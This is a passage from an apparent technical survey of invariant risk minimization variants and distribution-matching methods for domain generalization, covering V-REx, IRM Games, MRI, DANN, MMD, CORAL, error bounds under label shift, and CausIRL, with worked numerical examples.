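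One remedy is to allow small violations. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) studies a constraint that the derivative be within ε of zero. Kamath and colleagues report that the paper bounds the number of examples needed to get close to the result with unlimited data. This addresses the sampling error but not the gap between IRM and IRMv1. Addressing that gap would require the classifier's loss to be within ε of the lowest loss any classifier could achieve on the same features, and how to implement this was an open problem.

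### Networks that fit every label

The penalty also has little effect when a network is large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative in every environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the derivative changes with w. As the loss approaches zero, so does the penalty, whichever features the network uses. A network that memorizes every label, including the flipped ones in Colored MNIST, reduces the whole IRMv1 objective to zero at any λ.

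To look for this in practice, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with millions of parameters, on Colored MNIST. Over the last 50 passes through the data, the IRMv1 penalty approached zero. Two modified versions of the method kept a larger penalty but had higher test accuracy, 68.1% and 66.8% against 64.7% for IRMv1. This fits the theorem, but the evidence is indirect because the methods differ in more than how far the penalty falls.

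Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, is meant to reduce overfitting. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* explains that it replaces the single best classifier for each environment with a probability distribution over classifiers, which reflects the uncertainty that a small dataset leaves. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments, it raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 66.5%. Another approach removes connections from the network so that it cannot memorize as much.

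### Equalizing the risks: V-REx

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the losses themselves instead of their derivatives. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, starts from the worst case over mixtures of the training environments and extends it to mixtures with negative weights. For m environments and a minimum weight λ_min, the objective is

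(1 − m·λ_min) max_e R^e(f) + λ_min Σ_e R^e(f).

With λ_min = 0, the objective is the largest training risk, which favours colour over shape in Colored MNIST. With λ_min = −1, it is twice the larger of the two training risks minus the smaller. The colour rule then scores 2 × 20% − 10% = 30% and the shape rule scores 25%, so the objective favours shape. This extrapolates from the training environments to one where colour is less reliable than in either.

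In practice, Krueger and colleagues found a penalty on the variance of the risks simpler, more stable and more effective. This version, V-REx, is

minimize Σ_e R^e(f) + β Var_e(R^e(f)).

V-REx corrects the choice of predictor in the example with two binary inputs. The two training risks are equal only if a = b or a + b = 2.5, and the invariant predictor, a = b = 0.8, has the lowest loss of all those that meet either condition. In the example with unequal risks, V-REx also favours X₁ over the other invariant predictor, because the loss of X₁ is constant across environments.

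Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) note in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They propose a slightly different penalty with a rule for choosing its weight, and report that it finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), REx's creators also claim that it is robust to covariate shift in cases where IRM easily fails.

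### A classifier for each environment: IRM Games

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, remove the restriction to linear classifiers. Every training environment has its own classifier w^e, and all predictions use the average of these classifiers, w^av:

minimize Σ_e R^e(w^av∘Φ),

subject to each w^e minimizing R^e(w^av∘Φ) while the other classifiers stay fixed.

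Training updates each environment's classifier in turn, moving it in the direction that lowers the average classifier's loss in that environment. The constraint describes a Nash equilibrium, where changing only one environment's classifier cannot lower the loss in that environment.

The central theorem is that the average classifiers at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. This holds because each environment can bring the average to any value by changing its own classifier. Suppose there are two environments, the best prediction for the first at some feature value is 0.6, and the second environment's classifier outputs 0.2. The first environment's classifier can output 1.0, which brings the average to 0.6. If an environment can't reduce its risk by changing its classifier, the average must already be optimal for it. The theorem requires only that sums and multiples of classifiers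 belong to the same class, which is true of linear models, kernel methods and networks of any depth with rectified linear units.

With flexible classifiers, the mixed rule in the two-input example is not an equilibrium, because the first environment's classifier would change to raise the prediction from 0.294 towards 0.385. IRM Games therefore closes the gap between IRM and IRMv1 in principle. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues report that its accuracy is similar to or better than IRMv1's on several datasets and varies much less between runs.

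However, the theorem identifies the equilibria but doesn't guarantee that taking turns leads to one. It also doesn't remove the sampling problem, because an equilibrium is an exact condition. A second theorem justifies fixing Φ as the identity map, but it covers only invertible representations, which cannot discard colour. It therefore applies only if the best prediction from the whole input is already the same in all environments.

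### Conditioning on the label: MRI

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to its lack of any direct comparison between environments. They point out that for squared error, the IRMv1 constraint sets E[fY] equal to E[f²] separately in each environment. E[f²] can differ between environments, so the constraint does not force anything to be equal across them. For the mixed rule, E[fY] and E[f²] are both 0.70 in one environment and 0.67 in the other. Full IRM, by contrast, requires the mean label given the prediction f to equal f in every environment, so that conditional mean is the same across environments.

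Their alternative, which they call MRI, reverses the condition. Instead of a constant mean label given the features, it requires a constant mean prediction given the label, E[f(X)|Y]. The practical version, MRI-v1, is

minimize the average of R^e(f),

subject to E[f(X)Y] being the same in every training environment.

For a linear model this constraint is linear, so the problem is convex and training cannot end in a poor local minimum. In the two-input example, the constraint is 0.70a + 0.10b = 0.65a + 0.15b, which simplifies to a = b. The rule with the lowest loss that satisfies this constraint is the invariant one.

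Huh and Baidya tested this on a variant of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise. Colour matched the label in 100% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives results in the test environment. The oracle was trained on data in which colour was unrelated to the label.

| Method | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80% |
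| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90% |
| Oracle | 0.24 | 94% |

The augmented Lagrangian method enforces a constraint more carefully than the ordinary penalty does. It adds a term whose weight grows for as long as the constraint is violated, so the penalty itself can stay moderate. This fixed one fault of IRMv1, which often ended with predictions near zero under the ordinary penalty. IRMv1 still differed from MRI-v1 in loss but not in accuracy, as one would expect if IRMv1 had found something like the mixed rule.

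### Better starting features

The algorithm made an even larger difference on the original Colored MNIST, raising IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66% in Huh and Baidya's experiments. The objective was the same in both cases, so the low accuracy with the ordinary penalty came from the optimization. This agrees with the earlier finding that IRMv1 works on Colored MNIST only if λ rises at the right time.

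*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, proposes constructing a rich set of features before training with the penalty. This changes where the optimization starts but not which predictors have zero penalty, so it cannot by itself close the gap between IRM and IRMv1.

### Total variation

Another group of methods changes how the penalty combines the derivatives from different environments. As Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain, Lai and Wang had shown in 2024 that the IRMv1 penalty is a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. Image restoration uses the version based on absolute values because it removes noise without blurring edges. By analogy, Lai and Wang replaced the average squared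 derivative in IRMv1 with the square of the average absolute derivative:

minimize the average of R^e(Φ) + λ (average of |∇_w R^e(w·Φ)|)².

If the derivatives in two environments are 0 and 0.1, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.005 and the new penalty is 0.0025. Both are zero only when every derivative is zero. The mixed rule therefore has zero penalty under either version when the classifier is fixed at 1, as in IRMv1.

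In OOD-TV-IRM, Wang and colleagues also let λ depend on the representation. A second network computes λ from the parameters of Φ, and training adjusts this network to maximize the penalty while adjusting Φ to minimize the total loss. The method is meant to concentrate the penalty on representations with spurious features.

One experiment trained models to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950, with each decade as an environment, and tested them on houses built between 1950 and 2000. The mean squared error was 0.459 for IRMv1, 0.401 with the absolute-value penalty, and 0.338 when λ was also learned. On satellite land-cover data, the absolute-value penalty alone was slightly less accurate than IRMv1, at 64.2% against 64.7%, but also learning λ raised accuracy to 66.7%.

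The theory is weaker than these results. A larger λ has no effect on a predictor whose penalty is zero, so adjusting λ cannot exclude the mixed rule or a network that has memorized its labels. Wang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges, but they assume that the k-th step has length 1/k^p for some p > 1. These lengths have a finite sum, so the parameters must converge whether or not they reach a solution.

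When nobody has recorded the environments, one extension infers them from additional information, such as year of construction or latitude and longitude, by looking for the division of the data that gives the largest penalty.

### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea of REx to the IRMv1 penalty in order to compensate for training environments that are too similar. Extrapolation needs a quantity that is an average over the data, and the square of an average gradient is not one. They therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging:

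J_e(Φ) = E[(∇_w ℓ(w·Φ(X^e), Y^e))²] at w = 1.

One of their methods, v-IRMv1, replaces the IRMv1 penalty with the sum of the J_e plus γ times their variance. The other, mm-IRMv1, combines the maximum and sum in the same way as REx, with a minimum weight α_min that can be negative.

They tested both on a ten-variable version of the three-variable model, with two training environments. A parameter e sets the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects. When e was 0.2 in one environment and 1 in the other, mm-IRMv1 reduced the average squared error in the weights on the causes from 0.80 to 0.22. When the values were 0.2 and 0.6, it reduced the error from 1.42 to 1.01. The correct weights are all 1, so a rule that ignored the causes would have an error of 1. Extrapolation helped when the environments differed moderately, but neither method recovered the causes when the environments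 were similar.

On Colored MNIST with the ResNet-18, v-IRMv1 had the highest accuracy of the three (68.1%), but its calibration error (10.5%) was almost the same as IRMv1's (10.4%). Its higher accuracy is therefore not clear evidence of greater invariance. On two datasets of photographs and drawings, the differences in accuracy between v-IRMv1 and IRMv1 were smaller than the variation between runs.

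When labels are noisy, squaring before averaging penalizes even an invariant predictor, because its errors in both directions cancel in the average derivative but their squares do not. In the two-input example, J_e is 0.23 in both environments for the invariant rule, and 0.09 and 0.11 for the mixed rule. The maximum-based penalty ranks the invariant rule ahead of the mixed rule only if α_min is below about −6.5. J_e is zero only if every prediction is zero or equals its label, so with noisy labels a very large λ leads to predicting zero.

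### Changing noise and missing environments

V-REx and MRI succeed with two binary inputs partly because the invariant relation is equally noisy in every environment. But in the three-variable example, where X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect, X₁ and the noise in Y have a variance σ² that differs between environments. The table shows the rule each method favours in each example as its penalty becomes very strong, assuming unlimited data and, in the three-variable example, linear rules. IRM Games has no penalty, so the table shows its best equilibrium with flexible classifiers.

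| Method | Two binary inputs | Three-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Both inputs | X₁ |
| V-REx | X₁ | X₂ |
| IRM Games | X₁ | X₁ |
| MRI-v1 | X₁ | Always zero |
| Total variation | Both inputs | X₁ |
| Extrapolated penalty | Always zero | Always zero |

V-REx rules out the causal predictor because its squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear rule with equal errors is Ŷ = X₂, which has an error of 1 in both and fails completely if an intervention changes X₂. Under MRI-v1, E[fY] must be constant across environments, but for the rule aX₁ + bX₂ it equals σ²(a + 2b). This requires a = −2b, and the best rule that satisfies it always predicts zero. Huh and Baidya state the underlying assumption that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features are the same everywhere, which a hospital with sicker patients would violate.

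Like IRM, these methods need enough different environments. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires the same number of environments but also assumes Gaussian features. IRM Games keeps the linear guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues, including its requirement on the number of environments. The earlier combination of two spurious features has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments, so its risk, E[fY] and derivatives are also the same in both, and extrapolation cannot expose it.

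How the environments vary can matter as much as their number. Kamath and colleagues consider finitely many possible inputs and labels, whose probabilities depend on a parameter that varies between environments. If this dependence is analytic, so that its behaviour in one small range determines it everywhere, almost any two training environments identify all the predictors that satisfy full IRM across the whole family of environments. Their proof for the version with a linear classifier needs infinitely many training environments. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many may not be enough, because the relation can change outside the range the training environments cover.

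Memorization is harder to exclude. If the labels are 1 and −1, a network that reproduces every training label exactly satisfies every condition in the table, whatever features it uses. Its risks and their derivatives are all zero, E[fY] is 1 in every environment, and no environment in IRM Games can lower its risk by changing its classifier.

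## Matching feature distributions across environments

Distribution matching, which makes P(Φ) the same in every environment, is older than IRM. Muandet and colleagues used kernel methods for this. Later methods do it inside a neural network, by adding a penalty to ordinary training:

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) + λ Σ_{e<e'} dist(P(Φ(X^e)), P(Φ(X^e'))).

The second sum covers every pair of training environments, and the methods differ mainly in the distance they use. Unlike the penalties in IRMv1 and V-REx, which depend on the labels through the loss, this penalty uses only the inputs, so it also suits domain adaptation.

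The number of environment pairs grows quadratically, from 45 for ten environments to 4,950 for a hundred. Chevalley and colleagues note that this growth can make the pairwise penalty impractical, and their method, CausIRL, compares two random mixtures of environments instead.

### An adversary that guesses the environment

If nobody can tell from the features which environment an example came from, the features are distributed alike. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a training method, DANN. Alongside Φ and the classifier w, they train a second classifier, a, that guesses the environment from the features. With labels in every training environment, the objective is

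min over Φ and w, max over a, of Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) − λ Σ_e E[−log a_e(Φ(X^e))],

where a_e is the probability that the adversary assigns to environment e. The adversary a tries to reduce its own loss, while Φ tries to increase it and also to keep the label loss low. In the original version, for domain adaptation, only the training environment contributes to the label loss.

A gradient reversal layer between Φ and the adversary lets ordinary gradient descent train all three parts at once. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so a step in Φ that would have helped the adversary instead makes features from different environments harder to tell apart.

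The adversary's error rate ε also gives an estimate, 2(1 − 2ε), of the distance between two environments. An error of 10% gives a distance of 1.6, and an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives zero. The estimate includes only differences that the adversary can detect, so Ganin and colleagues require the adversary to be at least as flexible as the label classifier.

In a small demonstration, the training environment was 300 labelled points arranged in two interlocking crescents, and the test environment was a similar set of points, rotated by 35° and without labels. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified both sets perfectly.

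### Kernel averages and covariances

Other methods replace the adversary with a formula, which avoids training two networks against each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar examples are within and between environments:

MMD² = E[k(z, z')] + E[k(v, v')] − 2E[k(z, v)].

Here z and z' are independent feature vectors from one environment, and v and v' come from the other. The kernel k measures similarity and is often Gaussian, for example k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

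CORAL, short for correlation alignment, which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, compares covariance matrices:

CORAL = ‖C − C'‖² / (4d²),

where C and C' are the covariance matrices of the d features in the two environments, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

For example, batch A could contain the feature vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and batch B could contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature takes the values 1 and −1 in both batches, so its distribution is the same in both. Both features have a variance of 2 in each batch (dividing by n − 1), but their covariance is 2 in A and −2 in B. The covariance matrices therefore differ by 4 in two entries, and the CORAL loss is (16 + 16)/16 = 2.

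For MMD, the two points within each batch have a similarity of e⁻⁴, about 0.018, and each point has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the average similarity within each batch is 0.509. Every point in A has a similarity of e⁻², about 0.135, to every point in B, so MMD² is 0.509 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.135, or about 0.75.

If B is instead a copy of A with 2 added to the first feature, its points are (3, 1) and (1, −1). MMD² is 0.82, but CORAL is zero because adding a constant does not change the covariance. Some implementations of CORAL therefore add the squared difference between the means.

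### The bound behind matching

The theoretical case for matching is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for domain adaptation. Apart from terms for sampling error, it is

test error ≤ training error + distance + λ*.

All three terms refer to classifiers that use the features Φ. Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and the distance is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single classifier h* in the class can achieve. It is unrelated to the penalty weight λ.

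The proof compares a classifier h with h*. If h makes a mistake on a test example, either h* makes a mistake there too or the two disagree. The test error of h is therefore at most the test error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on test data. This rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training data by at most the distance. The training disagreement is in turn at most the sum of their training errors, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

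DANN and similar methods reduce the first two terms and leave out λ*, since measuring it would require test labels. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this treats λ* as a constant, although it depends on Φ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where matching raises it from its lowest possible value to its highest:

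- Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2.
- Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2.

A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect in both environments, so λ* = 0 on the raw inputs. Suppose Φ adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. The features are then uniform between 0 and 1 in both environments, so their distributions match exactly. But the label is 1 in the upper half of this range in the training environment and in the lower half in the test environment. Any prediction at a given feature value is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other. A classifier's error rates in the two environments sum to 1, so one with no training errors gets every test example wrong.

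In this example, a single rule correctly labels every raw input, so the shift is a pure covariate shift on the inputs, but not on the features Φ produces. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the two environments' labelling rules. Under covariate shift, that term is zero only if the environments still share a labelling rule when the classifier is applied to features instead of raw inputs.

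*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that the distance is a maximum over classifiers, while the best joint error is a minimum over them. A Φ that discards information supports fewer classifiers, so it can lower the distance but also raise the best joint error.

Domain generalization avoids part of this problem because every training environment has labels. A representation that aligned cows from one training country with camels from another would raise the training loss. But the training labels can't reveal the same mistake in a country with no training data.

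### When the test environment is unseen

In domain generalization, nobody can measure the distance in this bound, because it involves the features of an environment that supplied no data.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, recover a bound by assuming that the new environment is close to a mixture of the training environments. A mixture draws each example from training environment i with some probability π_i. If every pair of training environments is within a distance ε, any two mixtures are also within ε. The error in the new environment is then at most

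Σ_i π_i R^i(h) + γ + ε + (difference between labelling rules).

The weights π_i describe the mixture closest to the new environment, and γ is the distance between that mixture and the new environment. If the new environment is itself a mixture and all environments share one labelling rule, the bound reduces to Σ_i π_i R^i(h) + ε. Albuquerque and colleagues minimize ε with one adversary per training environment, each trained to distinguish that environment from all the others. Ten environments therefore need ten adversaries, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

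The simplified bound is true but gives no reason to match features. If the training environments share a labelling rule, a model's error on any mixture of them is exactly the weighted average of its errors in each, however far apart they are. The ε is therefore unnecessary, and the same guarantee applies to a model trained by ERM that does well in every training environment. Matching might still help outside the mixtures if it brings the new environment's features closer to the training ones, but we cannot tell from training data whether it does. Albuquerque and colleagues report that their method also worked in experiments where their assumptions probably did not hold.

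The assumption also excludes the cases that motivated IRM. In any mixture of Colored MNIST's two training environments, colour disagrees with the label 10% to 20% of the time, compared with 90% in the test environment. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) makes a similar assumption about mixtures in feature space.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) describes what matching leaves out in terms of information. If D is the environment, the total shift is

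I(Φ; D) + I(Y; D | Φ).

Matching reduces the first term, which is the information that the features carry about the environment. The second term is the information that the environment adds about the label once the features are known. It is zero when P(Y|Φ) is the same in every environment, which is the condition behind ICP. According to the same analysis, matching helps in the test environment when label noise is low.

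### When label frequencies differ

Matching P(Φ) across environments forces classification errors when the label frequencies differ. Suppose that P(Y = 1) is 0.5 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. If Φ has the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses only Φ assigns label 1 to the same share q of examples in each. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.5| in the first environment and |q − 0.9| in the second, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.4 for any q.

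A classifier that is perfect in the first environment has q = 0.5. Of 100 examples from the second environment, 90 belong to class 1 and 10 to class 0, but the classifier assigns 50 to each class. At best, it correctly labels 50 of the class 1 examples and all 10 of the class 0 examples, so its accuracy is at most 60%.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example in an appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* but mistakenly state that the accuracy is at most 20%. It is always between 40% and 60%. Even if all ten true zeros are among the 50 examples labelled 1, the other 40 are correct. Their broader point still holds, since always predicting 1 would be 90% accurate, and a classifier trained without matching could be perfect in both environments if the classes look the same in each.

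Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching. For two classes,

error in S + error in T ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Φ))²,

where d(Y) and d(Φ) are the distances between environments S and T in their label distributions and feature distributions. The bound applies when d(Y) is at least d(Φ). Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the result to any number of classes. More data or a better classifier cannot avoid it. The only way to bring the bound down to zero is to let the features differ between environments by as much as the labels do.

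For label frequencies of 0.5 and 0.9, d(Y) is about 0.38, so with perfectly matched features the bound is about 7%, whereas counting gives 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not always tight. In their example with shifted intervals, both classes are equally common in both environments, so the bound is zero even though the errors sum to 1.

They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In four such tasks, test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while training accuracy kept improving. This is what the theory predicts if longer training matches the features more closely. But the digits also look different across the collections, so Φ might have aligned the wrong digits with each other, which would produce a similar decline.

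### Matching within each class

Conditional matching requires only P(Φ|Y) to be the same in every environment, so the proportion of cows can differ between countries. An adversarial version uses a separate environment classifier for each class.

Matching the feature distribution within each class, P(Φ|Y), removes the conflict with label shift. If the label is a deterministic function of the input, a representation that outputs the correct label has the same P(Φ|Y) in every environment, even when label frequencies differ. The same representation would violate plain matching, which requires P(Φ) to be the same in every environment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition generalized label shift, because it requires each class to have the same distribution across environments only in the features, not in the raw inputs.

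When the condition holds, the classifier's error rate for each class is the same in every environment. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of class 0 and 10% of class 1. Its total error is 7.5% when the classes are equally common and 9.5% when class 1 makes up 90% of the examples, and no change in frequencies can raise it above 10%. So the worst-case error over label frequencies is the error for the hardest class, which training data can estimate. For imperfect matching, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the errors in two environments differ by at most

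‖P_S(Y) − P_T(Y)‖₁ · B + 2(k − 1)Δ,

where the first factor sums the absolute differences in label frequencies, B is the error for the hardest class in environment S, k is the number of classes, and Δ is the largest difference between the environments in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another.

Domain adaptation has no test labels, so it can't match features within each class directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate the test label frequencies, then reweight the training examples to those frequencies before matching the features. For example, suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to 90% of the examples that belong to it and 5% of those that don't, and it labels 81.5% of the test examples as class 1. If a share p truly belongs to class 1, then 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.815, which gives p = 90%. Domain generalization has labels in every training environment,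 so it can match features within each class directly, but it still has to assume that P(Φ|Y) is the same in the unseen environment.

Conditional matching fails when the inputs cause a noisy label and their distribution differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a label that is a fixed function of the input, flipped with a fixed probability. For instance, let X be 0 or 1, and let Y equal X with probability 0.75 in every environment. X is then an invariant feature, and ERM would learn the right rule. But if P(X = 1) is 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 in another, P(X = 1 | Y = 1) is 0.75 in the first and about 0.92 in the second, so conditional matching rejects X.

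Adding features does not solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that for almost every pair of input distributions in this model, only an uninformative representation satisfies conditional matching. The argument depends on the noise, because without it the correct label would itself be a feature that satisfies the condition.

Another difficulty is that each class needs enough examples in each environment. On a camera-trap dataset with very unequal class frequencies, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) lists average accuracies of 68.7% for DANN and 70.3% for its conditional version, both below ERM's 75.3%.

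### When frequencies and appearances both change

Yeom and colleagues study the case where the label frequencies and the appearance of each class change together, as when a new habitat has a different mix of species and different lighting. They hold out one environment i and compare it with the pool of the others. Let π_i(c) be the frequency of class c in the held-out environment and π(c) its frequency in the pool. They prove that the held-out risk is at most

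pooled risk + Σ_c |π_i(c) − π(c)| · R_c + L Σ_c π_i(c) · W(P_{i,c}, P_c).

The middle term accounts for the change in class frequencies, weighted by R_c, the pooled risk for class c. A class the model already predicts well therefore adds little, even if it becomes much more common. The last term accounts for the change in appearance. P_{i,c} and P_c are class c's feature distributions in the two sets. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that features must move to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how fast the loss changes with the features.

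RC-ALIGN adds an alignment loss to the usual classification loss. This loss pulls each example's features towards the average features of its class in the other environments and away from the averages of other classes. Training repeatedly holds out one environment, takes a trial step on the rest, and then adjusts the original model so that taking such a step produces a model that does well on the held-out environment.

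The theorem meant to justify the alignment loss adds nothing to the first bound. It bounds the average Wasserstein distance by the sum of the alignment loss, the spread of the features within classes, and the diameter of the feature space. But a Wasserstein distance can never exceed the diameter of the space, so the inequality would hold for any non-negative loss. For an environment outside the training set, the guarantee also includes that environment's distance to a mixture of the training environments, which, like γ, nobody can measure in advance.

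The experiments give the alignment loss better support. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four sources, adding it to ERM raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. During training, the loss also correlated with the gap between test and training error (r = 0.69), though both change as a network learns and could move together for other reasons.

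## Distribution matching as a simulated intervention

The error bounds behind distribution matching give little reason to expect it to work in an unseen environment. Chevalley and colleagues instead start from a causal model in which comparing feature distributions is a way to check whether the environment affects the features. Their method, CausIRL, makes the comparison by changing how often each environment occurs in the data.

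### The causal graph

The label Y and the environment D both act on a set of hidden generative factors, and these factors produce the input X. Y and D are independent because neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The factors that D acts on directly are the "style" variables.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) gives a medical example of possible factors. Eleven clinics in Thailand used a neural network to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels. Here Y is the patient's condition, D is the clinic and X is the photograph. Vessel damage depends on Y, and camera wear depends on D. The photograph's brightness may depend on both, for instance if staff at some clinics leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. Brightness and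 camera wear are then style variables, but vessel damage is not.

This problem is anticausal because the label affects the input. The assumption that Y and D are independent is strong, since it requires the disease to be equally common among patients at every clinic.

### Invariance as the absence of an effect

Chevalley and colleagues call a representation invariant if D has no total causal effect on the features Z = Φ(X). The total effect combines all the paths from D to Z. If do(D = d) stands for an intervention that sets the environment to d, the condition is

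P(Z | do(D = d)) = P(Z | do(D = d')) for all environments d and d'.

Nobody has to carry out these interventions, because nothing in the graph causes D, so P(Z | do(D = d)) is the distribution of the features in the data from environment d.

The condition has an equivalent form in which D keeps varying but its distribution changes. If q(d) is the new frequency of environment d, the features have the distribution

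P_q(Z) = Σ_d q(d) P(Z | D = d).

If the features have the same distribution in every environment, they have that distribution under every choice of q. The converse also holds, because q can put all its weight on a single environment. We can therefore check invariance either by fixing D at each value in turn, as ordinary distribution matching does, or by changing the proportions of the environments, as CausIRL does.

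Both checks rely on Y and D being independent. If the clinic influenced how common the disease is, D would have a total effect, through Y, on every feature that reveals the disease. The definition would then exclude all of these features, which is the label-shift problem in causal terms. If patients with the disease preferred certain clinics, D would have no effect on Y, but the feature distributions would still differ between clinics. Matching these distributions would remove useful information that the definition does not exclude.

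Even when Y and D are independent, the definition permits some spurious features. In Colored MNIST, half of the digits are red in every environment, so colour satisfies the definition even though its relation to the label changes. According to the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), methods that match P(Φ) either assume that P(Y|Φ) is also constant or enforce this separately. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) similarly concludes that methods that learn from several environments, including feature matching, enforce conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a prediction to be unaffected by style. Pairs of inputs with the same content in different styles would give a classifier stronger information, but they are generally considered harder to obtain than additional environments.

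The condition also covers all values of D, but it can be tested only on the values in the training data. Suppose the training environments have D = 0 and D = 1, and one factor equals Y + D(D − 1) plus noise. This factor has the same distribution in both environments, but its mean is 6 higher in a new environment with D = 3.

### Random mixtures of environments

Each training step of CausIRL works as follows:

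1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from every training environment.
2. Cut each batch in two at a random point, chosen separately for each environment.
3. Pool all the first parts, and pool all the second parts.
4. Encode both pools with Φ and measure one distance between them, such as MMD or CORAL.
5. Update Φ and the classifier w to reduce the label loss plus λ times this distance.

For example, two clinics, A and B, might each supply ten photographs. Cutting A's batch after the eighth and B's after the third gives one pool with eight photographs from A and three from B, and a second with two from A and seven from B. Clinic A's share is 73% of the first pool and 22% of the second.

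The two pools are thus samples from the same environments under different distributions of D, as if someone had intervened on how often each clinic occurs. If the graph's assumptions hold and the features differ systematically between the pools, D must affect the features.

A single step can miss an effect of the environment on the features. If both batches are cut at the same point, the pools have the same composition, and the distance is zero on average for any Φ. With three environments, two different mixtures can also give the same feature distribution if the features of one environment are distributed like an equal mixture of the other two. Drawing new cuts at every step solves both problems, because features that depend on the environment cannot have the same distribution under all the mixtures.

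When label frequencies differ between environments, changing the mixture of environments also changes the label frequencies in the pooled data. If half of A's patients and 90% of B's have the disease, it occurs in about 61% of one pool and 81% of the other. The penalty then discourages features that reveal the disease, as pairwise matching would.

### The cost of one distance and of 45

For ten environments, the code in the appendix of the paper replaces a loop over all 45 pairs with a single comparison.

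CausIRL saves less computation than these numbers suggest, because the pools are larger than the batches. Suppose each of the ten environments supplies 32 examples. The three averages in MMD take 3 × 32² = 3,072 similarities per pair of environments, or 138,240 for all 45 pairs. Two pools of 160 examples take 3 × 160² = 76,800. CausIRL needs a little over half as many, and the ratio stays near one half with more environments.

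The compute saving is larger with CORAL, because the compute needed for a covariance matrix grows only linearly with the number of examples. A loop that recomputes both matrices for each of the 45 pairs processes 2,880 examples, while CausIRL processes 320. Computing each environment's matrix once and storing it would give the pairwise method most of the same saving.

Both methods have to encode the examples, which often takes most of the computation in a deep network. A single large comparison is still simpler to program than a loop and usually runs faster on a graphics processor.

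### What a softer constraint means

Chevalley and colleagues also describe their constraint as softer than matching every pair. The two pools usually contain examples from the same environments, so a difference between environments produces a smaller difference between pools.

For squared MMD, a short calculation that is separate from the paper gives the exact size of this reduction. A kernel is an inner product between transformed versions of its two arguments. Let μ_i be the average transformed feature vector in environment i, so that the squared MMD between environments i and j is ‖μ_i − μ_j‖². If environment i makes up a share q_i of one pool and q'_i of the other, the squared MMD between the pools is

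‖Σ_i (q_i − q'_i) μ_i‖².

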